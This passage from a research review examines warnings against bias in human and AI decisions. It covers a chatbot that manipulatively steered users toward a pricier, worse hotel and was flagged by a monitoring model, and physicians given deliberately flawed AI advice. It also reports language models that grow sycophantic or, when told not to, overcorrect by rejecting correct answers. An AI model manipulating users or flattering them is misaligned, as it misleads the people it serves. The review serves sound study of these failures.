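| Warning at the time, reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance compared with no intervention. In one decision, between two real hotels, the chatbot favoured the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without an intervention chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible warnings.

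With only 30 people in each group, the results in the table don't show that specific warnings work better than lists or that reminders work better than forcing functions. The dismissible warning did not do significantly better than the warning that required a reply or than either briefing, and both briefings came close to a significant effect. Unlike the briefings, the warnings named a single pattern and appeared at the moment of the decision, so a fair test of specificity would need a group that saw all five patterns listed at that moment.

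The required reply may have added little because it had no minimum length and nobody checked its content. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may have competed for the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. People may also have come to resent being interrupted by warnings that were often false. In the group with dismissible warnings, the monitoring model raised about four false alarms per person and missed about one of the ten planned manipulations, so nearly a third of its warnings were false when judged against the researchers' script. The rate was similar in the group that had to reply.

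The dismissible warnings changed behaviour despite the false alarms. Their drawbacks are not fully known, because the reported compliance figures cover only decisions in which the chatbot was steering people. Those who had become suspicious might also have rejected its good suggestions.

By the researchers' measures, better decisions did not depend on people recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the planned manipulations. Those who saw dismissible warnings did not flag significantly more messages or report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. They may have responded to the warnings without thinking much about them, or seen no point in flagging a message that already had a warning.

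### Two trials with physicians in Pakistan

Most of these participants were members of the public, and little depended on their answers. Two trials in Pakistan tested physicians who had been trained to use AI. In the first, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

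The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference materials and recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with serious errors inserted into three of the six. The others received the recommendations unaltered. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

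Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the accuracy of the leading diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points. These figures cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If it did no harm in the other three, the average score in the cases with errors was about 28 points lower.

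Consulting the AI was voluntary, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants did so. The trial shows that doctors with substantial training can lose a lot of accuracy when the advice is wrong, even if they are free to ignore it. It doesn't show whether the course reduced the loss, because it had no untrained group.

Automation bias also may not account for the whole loss. The comparison group received correct advice on the same cases, which probably raised its scores, so a physician who ignored a flawed recommendation might still score lower than a colleague who had a correct one. To measure how much the flawed advice misled people, the researchers would have needed a third group with no AI, like the one in the meals experiment.

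In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As before, physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues when they opened the AI's panel.

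The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. It was the same for every case and reminded physicians that the system could be wrong. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of their ratings determined the light's colour.

Lahore University of Management Sciences set out the rules for the light's colour when it registered the trial. The light was red if average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that level and 100%, and green only at 100%. Standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

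Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw neither (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. The score again covers all six cases, so the gain could come from rejecting wrong advice, making better use of correct advice, or both.

### What the traffic light adds

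The accuracy figure is a generic warning with a number attached. The traffic light is specific because it identifies which recommendation deserves suspicion, but unlike "beware of anchoring" or "rule out pulmonary embolism", it doesn't name a bias or an alternative diagnosis. If the AI diagnosed a flare-up and the light turned red, the doctor would know to look harder, but she would still have to think of pulmonary embolism herself.

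Telling people when to be suspicious could be very useful. Doctors who saw the bias list in the 2019 ECG trial had to judge for themselves when it was relevant. A light that is usually orange for good advice and red for bad advice would leave them less to judge.

However, the trial does not show that the light caused the improvement, because the treatment group saw both cues and the control group saw neither. The accuracy figure might have made physicians more careful with all six cases, the light might have directed them to the three flawed ones, or the two cues might have worked only in combination. The researchers could separate these effects by adding a group that sees only the accuracy figure and another that sees only the light. A third group that sees randomly coloured lights would show whether the ratings matter or whether any coloured signal makes people look more closely.

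The light also depends on ratings from three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also supplied the advice. The researchers averaged ratings from different companies' models so that one model's misplaced confidence would matter less. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If a flare-up of lung disease looks like the obvious answer to all three but is wrong, the doctor sees a reassuring signal when she needs a warning.

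Averaging can also hide a disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and two models rate a wrong diagnosis at 95% while the third rates it at 85%. The average is about 92%, so the light is orange even though the third rating is below 90%. If the third rating were 70%, the average would fall to about 87% and the light would turn red. Because the colour depends on the models' confidence ratings under the trial's rules, a model whose ratings are routinely too high makes red lights rarer.

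The models may look like better judges than they would be in a hospital because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations. GPT-5.1 may detect these flaws more easily than a mistake that it made itself and would repeat when asked to check. Half of the recommendations were also wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rarer, the same light would have fewer chances to help and more chances to turn red over correct advice.

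### Teaching people about automation bias

Long before doctors had chatbots, aviation researchers tried the more direct approach of telling people about automation bias. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from an automated aid, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested people alone and in pairs on simulated flight tasks. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction from the aid) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the aid didn't flag). This is consistent with people being able to doubt an instruction they receive but having no reason to look for a problem when the aid gives no alert. Working in pairs did not protect people from either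 error.

The benefit did not carry over to professionals. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that neither training about the bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had an effect on airline pilots. This is similar to what happened when clinicians learned about their own biases, although the pilots were warned about the specific bias being tested.

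People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people operated a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen failures later checked its diagnoses against more of the available information. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the experiment was very small.

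Medical schools have begun to combine the two methods. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year students heard a lecture on the abilities and limitations of AI and then worked through diagnoses with a chatbot. For practising doctors, the equivalent of Bahner's training would be a set of real cases that their hospital's own system had got wrong. Like the catalogues of past diagnostic errors, these cases would prepare doctors best for the kinds of failure that had already happened.

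### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act nevertheless makes awareness of automation bias part of the human oversight required for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants and many AI-based medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, override its output and stop it. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

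This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act names a bias but does not prescribe a design to counter it, so a provider might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual, an on-screen banner, a training course or an interface that hides the AI's answer until the doctor has entered her own. The experiments give little reason to expect these to work equally well. The provision also mentions only overreliance, not the rejection of correct advice.

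Another part of Article 14 is much closer to a forcing function. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some policing, migration and border uses are exempt. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed the match, though the rule doesn't guarantee that either of them looked carefully.

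Awareness of a bias is harder to establish. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify this as a problem for enforcement and question whether the law should require awareness instead of regulating the risk of automation bias directly. In the experiment with the cartoon dog, the most effective warning changed people's decisions without measurably raising their awareness. The pilots who had learned about automation bias performed no better for it. An inspector who tested only awareness could therefore reject the warning and approve teaching people about the bias.

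Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act places the awareness requirement on providers, although automation bias depends partly on conditions providers do not control. A hospital decides how many AI diagnoses a doctor must review in an hour and whether she has time to order a scan. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a competent doctor with 30 seconds per case may still accept the AI's diagnosis regardless of what it is. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that the standards would have to address how people behave with a system as well as what its provider has told them.

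## Experiments with bias warnings given to AI models

Experiments that gave bias warnings to AI models have found gains more often than trials with clinicians have. The gains depend heavily on the bias, and some warnings have made models worse.

### How a warning reaches a model

A developer can put a warning, such as "Beware of anchoring", in the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers. The model then receives the warning with every patient's record. The developer can instead ask the model to criticise its first answer and then decide again. This requires running the model two more times, whereas a warning only adds a few sentences to the prompt.

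The request for criticism can be entirely generic. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT to assign each of fourteen words to Sara or John. It gave "home", "children" and "wedding" to Sara, and "salary", "office" and "career" to John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", ChatGPT replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. He argues that models contain much information about biases and counter-evidence, but produce it only when prompted.

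Hills ran each of his examples more than ten times, with consistent results. But he did not ask a model that had just given a sound answer whether it could be wrong. A model that replied "yes, I could be wrong" to everything would look equally impressive in his examples, so a proper test has to measure whether the final answers improve.

### How researchers plant a bias

Researchers usually create a bias by adding a detail that should not affect the model's answer, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a particular answer. They ask the model the same question with and without the detail, and count a shift towards the suggested answer as bias.

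Many of these tests use a model as a judge. AI developers often have one model choose the better of two answers written by others, because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers plant a bias by changing how an answer looks without changing what it claims. JudgeBiasBench, a test set described in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), uses 500 pairs of answers for each bias. For biases unrelated to length, it also controls the length of the answers, so that a preference for longer text is not mistaken for another bias.

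### Early tests on medical questions

In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues proposed a method called "self-help", in which the model rewrites a biased prompt before answering it. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) reports that such methods work well when a prompt contains one bias but struggle when it contains several. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, borrowed two techniques meant for human crowdworkers. One, a prompt that made the model aware of the bias, led to more rational answers, while the other had little effect.

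The first large medical test came the same year. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) created BiasMedQA by adding one of seven sentences to each of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each added sentence pointed to a wrong answer. According to one, that answer was doctors' most frequent diagnosis in such cases, and according to another, the patient was convinced it was correct.

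GPT-4, the best of the six models tested, answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly and lost about five points on average when the sentences were present. It lost 14 points when the sentence claimed that most colleagues favoured the wrong answer, but almost none when the sentence said that the model had previously been confident in that answer.

A short warning about the relevant bias raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models but did not help the sixth, a small medical model. Warnings about cultural bias slightly lowered accuracy in three models, though no drop was statistically significant. Schmidgall and colleagues also tried adding worked examples of biased and unbiased answers. With these examples, GPT-4 scored 75.2% on the questions with planted sentences, higher than its score on the original questions. The examples must therefore have done something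 besides cancel the bias, and the warnings could have too.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used the same exam questions but replaced the single planted sentence with a simulated patient who insisted on a wrong self-diagnosis through three rounds of conversation and stressed whatever supported it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing among four options.

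Telling the models to look for bias in what the patient said had mixed results, ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7.8, with an average gain of 1.2. An instruction to "consider all relevant medical aspects" helped all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points and by 4.2 on average. Zuo and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily separate the patient's bias from the plausible symptoms that come with it. The broader instruction directs the model to the patient's condition rather than to anyone's reasoning, but it is not a content checklist because it names no diagnoses.

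These were mostly models from 2024. A warning was much less necessary for OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for longer reasoning. Without any instruction about bias, it scored 87.2% with an ordinary patient and 85.1% with the biased one.

### Seven biases in AI judges

The most direct comparison of generic and specific warnings comes from researchers at the bank Capital One. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three models as judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used 500 cases for each of seven biases:

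- position, a preference for the answer listed first;
- verbosity, a preference for longer answers;
- bandwagon, a preference for the answer that most people supposedly favour;
- sentiment, a preference for a positive tone;
- authority, a preference for answers that cite academic sources;
- confidence, a preference for answers that sound certain;
- formatting, a preference for polished layout.

For position bias, the researchers measured how often a judge made the same choice after they swapped the order of the answers. For the other six biases, they measured how often it picked the correct answer. In one authority bias case, the question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer was that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong answer was that the phone dies, with a citation to an invented 2021 paper.

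Authority bias was the hardest for all three judges. Without a specific warning, Claude chose correctly in 78.8% of the authority cases, gpt-oss in 71.2%, and Gemma in 51.0%, which is about chance. A warning that described authority bias before the judgement raised these figures to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%, respectively.

The warnings about biases other than authority helped much less. When given beforehand, they improved the average score by 0.7 points for Claude, 1.1 for gpt-oss and 2.1 for Gemma. Across all 21 combinations of model and bias, they raised 13 scores, left one unchanged and lowered seven. The largest drop was on position bias, where the warning reduced Claude's consistency from 87.4% to 85.6%.

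The ordinary prompt in these comparisons already included a generic warning to "avoid any potential bias" and be as objective as possible. The gains therefore measure how much a description of the particular bias adds to a general reminder. The descriptions were several sentences long and included instructions for the judge, such as to ignore whether references were present, so a bare "beware of authority bias" might achieve less.

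Scores improved more dependably when the judge examined its first choice for the named bias and then chose again. Of the 21 scores, 20 improved, and the exception was gpt-oss on position bias. *Debias It Yourself* (2026), which adapts several debiasing procedures from psychology for models, also found that guided self-revision gave the most consistent gains.

### Whether the critic needs to know the bias

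In all of those tests, the prompt described the bias the researchers had planted. Yin and colleagues then gave Claude two less informative versions of the request for criticism. In one, they asked whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the choice. In the other, they defined all seven biases without saying which applied. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, or of consistent choices for position bias.

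| Planted bias | No critic | Critic told the exact bias | Critic told "any systematic bias" | Critic given all seven definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 94.0 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Position | 87.4 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 84.4 | 80.8 | 84.4 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
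| Formatting | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Average gain | – | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

On average, the generic critic achieved a little over half of the specific critic's gain (1.8 points against 3.1), and the critic with the full list achieved about two-thirds. These averages only weakly support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that general self-criticism is nearly as effective as criticism aimed at the exact bias.

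More than three-quarters of the difference between the generic and specific critics comes from the verbosity and authority cases. In the 500 verbosity cases, Claude made 30 errors without a critic, 26 with the generic critic, 11 with the list and 7 with the critic told to look for verbosity bias. In the authority cases, the specific critic and the list both reduced its errors from 106 to 78, while the generic critic reduced them only to 96. On position and sentiment, the generic critic did slightly better than the specific one.

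This may be because longer answers and answers with citations are often better. A critic asked about bias in general may accept length or citations as good reasons for a choice, but few readers would defend choosing an answer because it came first. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Small differences in the table mean little. The same specific critic scored 91.8% on position bias in the main experiment, 92.6% in this one, and 91.2% in a further test with slightly different wording. The list appeared to worsen results on bandwagon bias, but only by five cases out of 500. The researchers compared the three critics only on Claude, whose scores were already high. Naming the bias could have had a larger or smaller effect on Gemma, which made far more errors.

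The experiment also lacks a condition in which the judge simply takes a second look. The ordinary prompt required a choice without an explanation, while the critic had to reason step by step, which alone may catch some errors. But the generic critic had the same chance to reason, so the 1.4-point gap between it and the specific critic is a fair estimate of what naming the bias added for Claude.

### Before the judgement or after it

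For authority bias, the timing of the warning seemed to matter more than how specific it was. Of the 106 authority cases that Claude got wrong under the ordinary prompt, a warning beforehand fixed 62, and criticism afterwards fixed 28. Judging by the accuracy figures, the warning turned only about three correct choices into wrong ones, and the criticism turned none.

The failures followed a pattern. In one case, the question was what link a paper on autism by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield had confirmed. The correct answer hesitantly denied any link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Claude chose the wrong answer, which said that Wakefield had documented one. As critic, Claude then noted that the research was fraudulent and that the paper had confirmed nothing, but concluded that the choice was unbiased because that answer addressed the question more directly.

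The critic thus had the information it needed to correct the error, but its task was to check whether the judgement was biased, not whether it was right. It also had instructions to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to classify ambiguous cases as unbiased. The warning given beforehand set no such threshold and included an explicit instruction to disregard citations. The gap between 62 and 28 may therefore be partly due to wording rather than timing. A critic instructed to recheck the facts regardless of motive might have corrected more of the errors.

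For other biases, criticism afterwards usually did better. On verbosity, it raised Gemma's score from 76.4% to 91.6%, while the warning beforehand lowered it to 75.4%. Scores were higher with criticism in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. Even on authority bias, gpt-oss scored almost the same with either method (82.4% and 82.8%). Yin and colleagues suggest using a warning when the format of the task makes the risk predictable and criticism when the bias depends on the content. They did not test the two together.

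### A detector trained on four biases

Developers can also train a separate model to find bias in a judge's choices. Yin and colleagues tested one called RBD-8B, which other researchers had trained on position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias. RBD-8B analyzed the judge's choice, and the judge then used that analysis to reconsider.

The detector was not trained on authority, confidence or formatting bias. In five of the nine tests on these biases, judges did worse with the detector than without it. The losses were small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, and all were on confidence and formatting. The detector improved all three judges on authority bias. The detector's prompt defined each bias, so a definition was not enough to make up for the missing training.

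The detector also failed on position bias, which it had been trained to catch, so unfamiliar biases cannot fully explain its failures. It lowered consistency on position bias in all three judges, and Gemma's fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. Yin and colleagues expect a detector trained on the new biases to do better on them. One detector's failure does not settle the separate question of whether training on some biases can carry over to others.

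### When the feature is not misleading

In the authority, confidence and formatting tests, the suspicious-looking answer was always the wrong one. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% on authority bias. Because the prompt also named the planted bias, the experiment could not show whether a judge had stopped overvaluing citations or had started penalizing them. The warnings reversed few correct choices, but this is weak evidence about overcorrection because the answer with the citation was never correct.

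Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave three AI judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations when comparing pairs of answers. The citations appeared in the correct answer in some pairs and in the wrong answer in others. The judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time, so the warnings did not make them reject correct answers just for having citations.

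The warnings did harm when the two answers were closer in quality. In 100 further pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two human reviewers agreed that the answer without citations was better in 91 of the pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges stopped rewarding the worse answer for its citations, but they increasingly declared a tie instead of choosing the better one. This was expected under the strictest instruction, which required ties, but some milder instructions also had this effect.

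The warning removed the judges' preference for citations but did not restore their ability to identify the better answer. Zhao and colleagues had the judges first strip the citations from both answers, keeping the reasoning, and then compare what was left. With this method, the judges chose the better plain answer 96.5% to 100% of the time.

Warnings against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, can also make a model too cautious. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models on questions in which the user stated a false belief. In some settings, an instruction not to be sycophantic reduced the rate of wrong answers matching that belief by up to 6.5 points. But with reasoning mode off, DeepSeek and Doubao also changed about 21% of their correct answers to expressions of uncertainty. Qwen did this far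 less often.

A more serious form of overcorrection is to ignore a user who is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test in which a simulated user tentatively suggested the correct answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. It found that models trained to be sceptical of users could reject true information too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports the same trade-off for several methods and traces it to parts of the models' networks that sycophancy and rational updating both seem to use.

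The trade-off may be avoidable. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model has too little space to finish its reasoning, caving in to a user and correcting a real mistake become more or less frequent together. With enough space, they no longer do, and pushback from the user does more good than harm. This fits the results for the Chinese models, which retreated into uncertainty less when they reasoned. A doctor who questions an AI's diagnosis would want the system to change its answer only when she has noticed something it missed.

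### An instruction that helped with framing and hurt elsewhere

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on a broader set of biases, thirty of which concerned judgement and decisions. On those thirty, an instruction meant to reduce bias made the models worse by 4.4 points overall, but the result varied widely between biases.

| Bias | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with the instruction | Change in points |
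|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Mental accounting | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Hyperbolic discounting is a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The disposition effect is the tendency of investors to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Mental accounting means treating money differently depending on where it came from or what it is for.

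Huang and colleagues report accuracy in two columns, "biased" and "neutral". The prompts in both columns contain the planted bias, although the labels suggest that only the first set does. The "neutral" prompts add an instruction to think carefully, rely on objective facts and evaluate all options fairly. This instruction does not name a bias, so the table shows what happened when the same generic warning met different biases, and has no results for warnings that name the bias.

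The study also defines accuracy unusually, counting an answer as accurate if it matches the one the model gave with neither the cue nor the instruction. If the instruction alone makes a model more cautious about investments, its answers will stop matching the original ones even if the cue has no more influence than before. To rule this out, the researchers would need to include the instruction in both prompts and vary only the cue. Huang and colleagues instead suggest that the instruction may interfere with rules of thumb that are valid in financial decisions. Either way, the instruction changed many answers that the cue had not changed.

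The harms are more certain than the benefits. Each model answered 100 pairs of questions for each bias, so a loss of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gain of under eight points easily could be, especially as it was picked out as one of the largest among thirty biases.

The instruction seemed to work best on the models' habit of choosing the first option in a survey question. Their independence from the order of the options improved by 40.5 points. In Huang and colleagues' example, however, the version with the instruction also lists the options in a different order. If a model would choose "get better" in any position, moving that answer from first place to third will make the model seem less biased toward the first option, even though its answer is the same. The reordering may account for much of the improvement.

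Adding detail to a prompt can also reduce one bias while increasing another. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases. They found that more detailed prompts reduced availability bias by up to 14.9% but increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character instead of the situation, by up to 8.8%.

### Best practices in place of a warning

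A generic warning also failed in a study of software decisions. Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, gave inexpensive models pairs of dilemmas with the same logic. In each pair, one dilemma contained a biasing phrase, and a model was counted as biased if its two decisions differed. Neither telling the model to make sure that its reasoning was "not influenced by any cognitive bias" nor telling it to reason step by step significantly reduced any of the eight biases tested.

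The researchers then had the models state the relevant best practices of software engineering before answering, and added these to the prompt as rules. One such rule might be to choose the more maintainable design when long-term maintenance is the goal. This reduced sensitivity to the biasing phrases by about 51% on average. Sovrano and colleagues believe the phrases had kept the models from using rules they could otherwise have applied.

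The method resembles a content checklist. Unlike Ely's lists, this one comes from the model itself, so it may be incomplete. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately left out warnings tailored to a single bias, so their study does not show whether best practices would also work better than such warnings.

### A warning about optimism

A model may also have a general bias that does not come from a cue. To test for this, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the chances of success and failure. The two answers should add up to 100%.

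Cho and Koshiyama call the discrepancy "skew". It is the estimate of success minus the success rate implied by the estimate of failure. If a model gives the student a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, the skew is 60 − (100 − 50), or 10 points, which they count as optimism. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic.

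Cho and Koshiyama tried a named-bias warning on one model, GPT-5.4, which had a skew of 10.0. They told the model that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and that it should correct for this. The idea came from Echterhoff and colleagues, who had found that awareness prompts partly reduced anchoring and framing effects. GPT-5.4's average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as removing about a third of the skew, and conclude that a user's warning cannot erase the bias.

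The warning clearly changed the estimates, but it may not have reduced the bias at all. Cho and Koshiyama do not report the skew after the warning, and it cannot be worked out from the average estimate. If the model followed the warning fully in the exam example, it would lower the chance of passing from 60% to 56% and raise the chance of failing from 50% to 54%. The skew would then be 56 − (100 − 54), which is still 10. Skew shrinks only when the two estimates come closer to adding up to 100%, and the warning did not include an instruction to do that.

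GPT-5.4 may not have had the bias that the warning described. In a smaller run, it gave good outcomes an average probability of 54.2% and bad ones 55.5%, so it rated both as more likely than not. That is inconsistent, but it isn't what most people mean by optimism. The scenarios also have no known outcomes, so nobody can tell whether 46.0 is a more accurate average than 49.5.

The same warning against optimism could do harm in a model with the opposite bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already gave low estimates for good outcomes, averaging 43.4%, and the warning would probably push them lower. Cho and Koshiyama did not test this. Anyone copying a warning from one model's instructions to another's would need to check that the second model has the same bias.

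### Why models might respond better than clinicians

Warnings do not always help models, as the failures on judgement and software decisions show. Still, AI judges improved with warnings, whereas bias reminders mostly had no effect in the clinical trials. One reason may be that a model receives the warning with every question, although it may still not affect the answer. Medical students could forget a seminar before their test, and users of the SLOW tool may have clicked past its prompts.

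The judges also had an easier task than doctors do. A doctor who realises that she has anchored on a flare-up must still think of pulmonary embolism, whereas a judge that rejected one answer had only one other to choose, which the researchers had made sure was correct. BiasMedQA's exam questions listed the right diagnosis too. Warnings might help models less if the models had to come up with the right answer themselves.

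The most effective warnings also matched the errors more closely than most warnings given to clinicians did. They described the bias that the researchers had planted in that case, whereas the doctors in Sibbald's 2019 trial had to work out which of five named biases applied. Claude was in a similar position when given all seven definitions, and its average gain was 2.1 points.

The clinical trials, most of which were small, would not have detected a gain of that size. Yin and colleagues could run 500 cases for each bias and repeat them under every condition. The contrast between models and clinicians may therefore be partly due to the greater precision of the experiments on models.

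Yin and colleagues offer an explanation close to Hills's. They think that models already contain the knowledge needed to judge fairly but do not use it by default, and that a warning prompts them to use it at the right moment. The Wakefield case supports the first half of this explanation, since Claude produced the relevant facts as soon as it had to criticise its choice. It also shows that producing the facts does not always change the answer.

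Most of these experiments used cues that were separate from the evidence, such as an invented citation, which a judge can ignore without losing useful information. In the hospital example, the patient's wheezing and long history of lung disease suggest a flare-up. They are real evidence and usually point to the right diagnosis, so an instruction to disregard them would be dangerous. None of these studies tested whether a doctor overseeing a warned model makes better decisions than one overseeing the same model without the warning.

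## Why warnings fall short when the list of biases is open-ended

In most of the experiments on AI models, researchers planted a bias and then tested a warning about it. A hospital that installs an AI system must instead guess which biases will mislead the system or the doctors who oversee it. A warning about anchoring is little help to a doctor who makes a different kind of error.

### How long the lists are

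In 2002, Croskerry listed thirty cognitive dispositions in emergency medicine. Huang and colleagues tested thirty biases in judgement and decision-making in *CogBias*. Nobody has shown that either list is complete.

Lists of biases in AI judges are still growing. The test set in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers twelve, twice as many as the earlier EvalBiasBench. It leaves out some items that earlier researchers had counted, such as the failure to notice a fallacy. The paper argues that this failure reflects a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, which makes it an error but not a bias. Croskerry and Norman have a similar disagreement about doctors, so the length of a list depends partly on what its compilers call a bias.

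Software can now extend the lists of biases. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) started from seven known biases and searched for more in seven fairly small open models used as judges. A larger model rewrote wrong answers to display a known bias, examined the judge's explanations for choosing them, and proposed new biases that might account for the mistakes. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per model.

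Those counts are probably too high. Lai and colleagues accepted a bias if rewriting answers to display it raised the judge's error rate by any amount, so a candidate bias with no real effect could pass by chance. They also found fewer biases in larger models of the same family (48, 27 and 19 as size increased), and most searches had nearly stopped finding new ones after four rounds. Each model's list may therefore be finite, but a designer would have to compile it again for every new model.

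Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal which biases belong on the list. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that seven models left out of their stated reasoning when making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found familiar ones, such as gender and race, and some that nobody had reported in these models, including fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

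### How many cases a list must cover

A long catalogue of biases would not matter much if a few of them caused nearly all the errors. What matters is coverage. If c is the share of cases for which a list contains the item the reader needs, then

accuracy = c × (accuracy when covered) + (1 − c) × (accuracy when not covered).

Kämmer and colleagues tested a content checklist that listed possible causes of breathlessness. Students' accuracy was 0.75 when the list included the correct diagnosis, 0.43 when it did not, and 0.49 with no aid. If the list includes the correct diagnosis in a fraction c of cases, students' overall accuracy with it is 0.43 + 0.32c. This equals the accuracy with no aid when c is about 19%, and below that the list makes students less accurate overall. A generic prompt to write down alternatives gave an accuracy of 0.53, which the list matches only when c reaches about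 31%.

These break-even points depend heavily on the loss of accuracy when the list omits the diagnosis, and that loss was not statistically significant. After adjustment for case difficulty, the list raised accuracy by 23 points when it included the diagnosis and lowered it by three when it did not, while the generic prompt raised it by four. The three lower rows of the table use the adjusted gains and vary only the loss.

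| Loss when the list lacks the diagnosis | Coverage needed to match no aid | Coverage needed to match the generic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages (6 points) | 19% | 31% |
| Adjusted estimate (3 points) | 12% | 27% |
| No loss | 0% | 17% |
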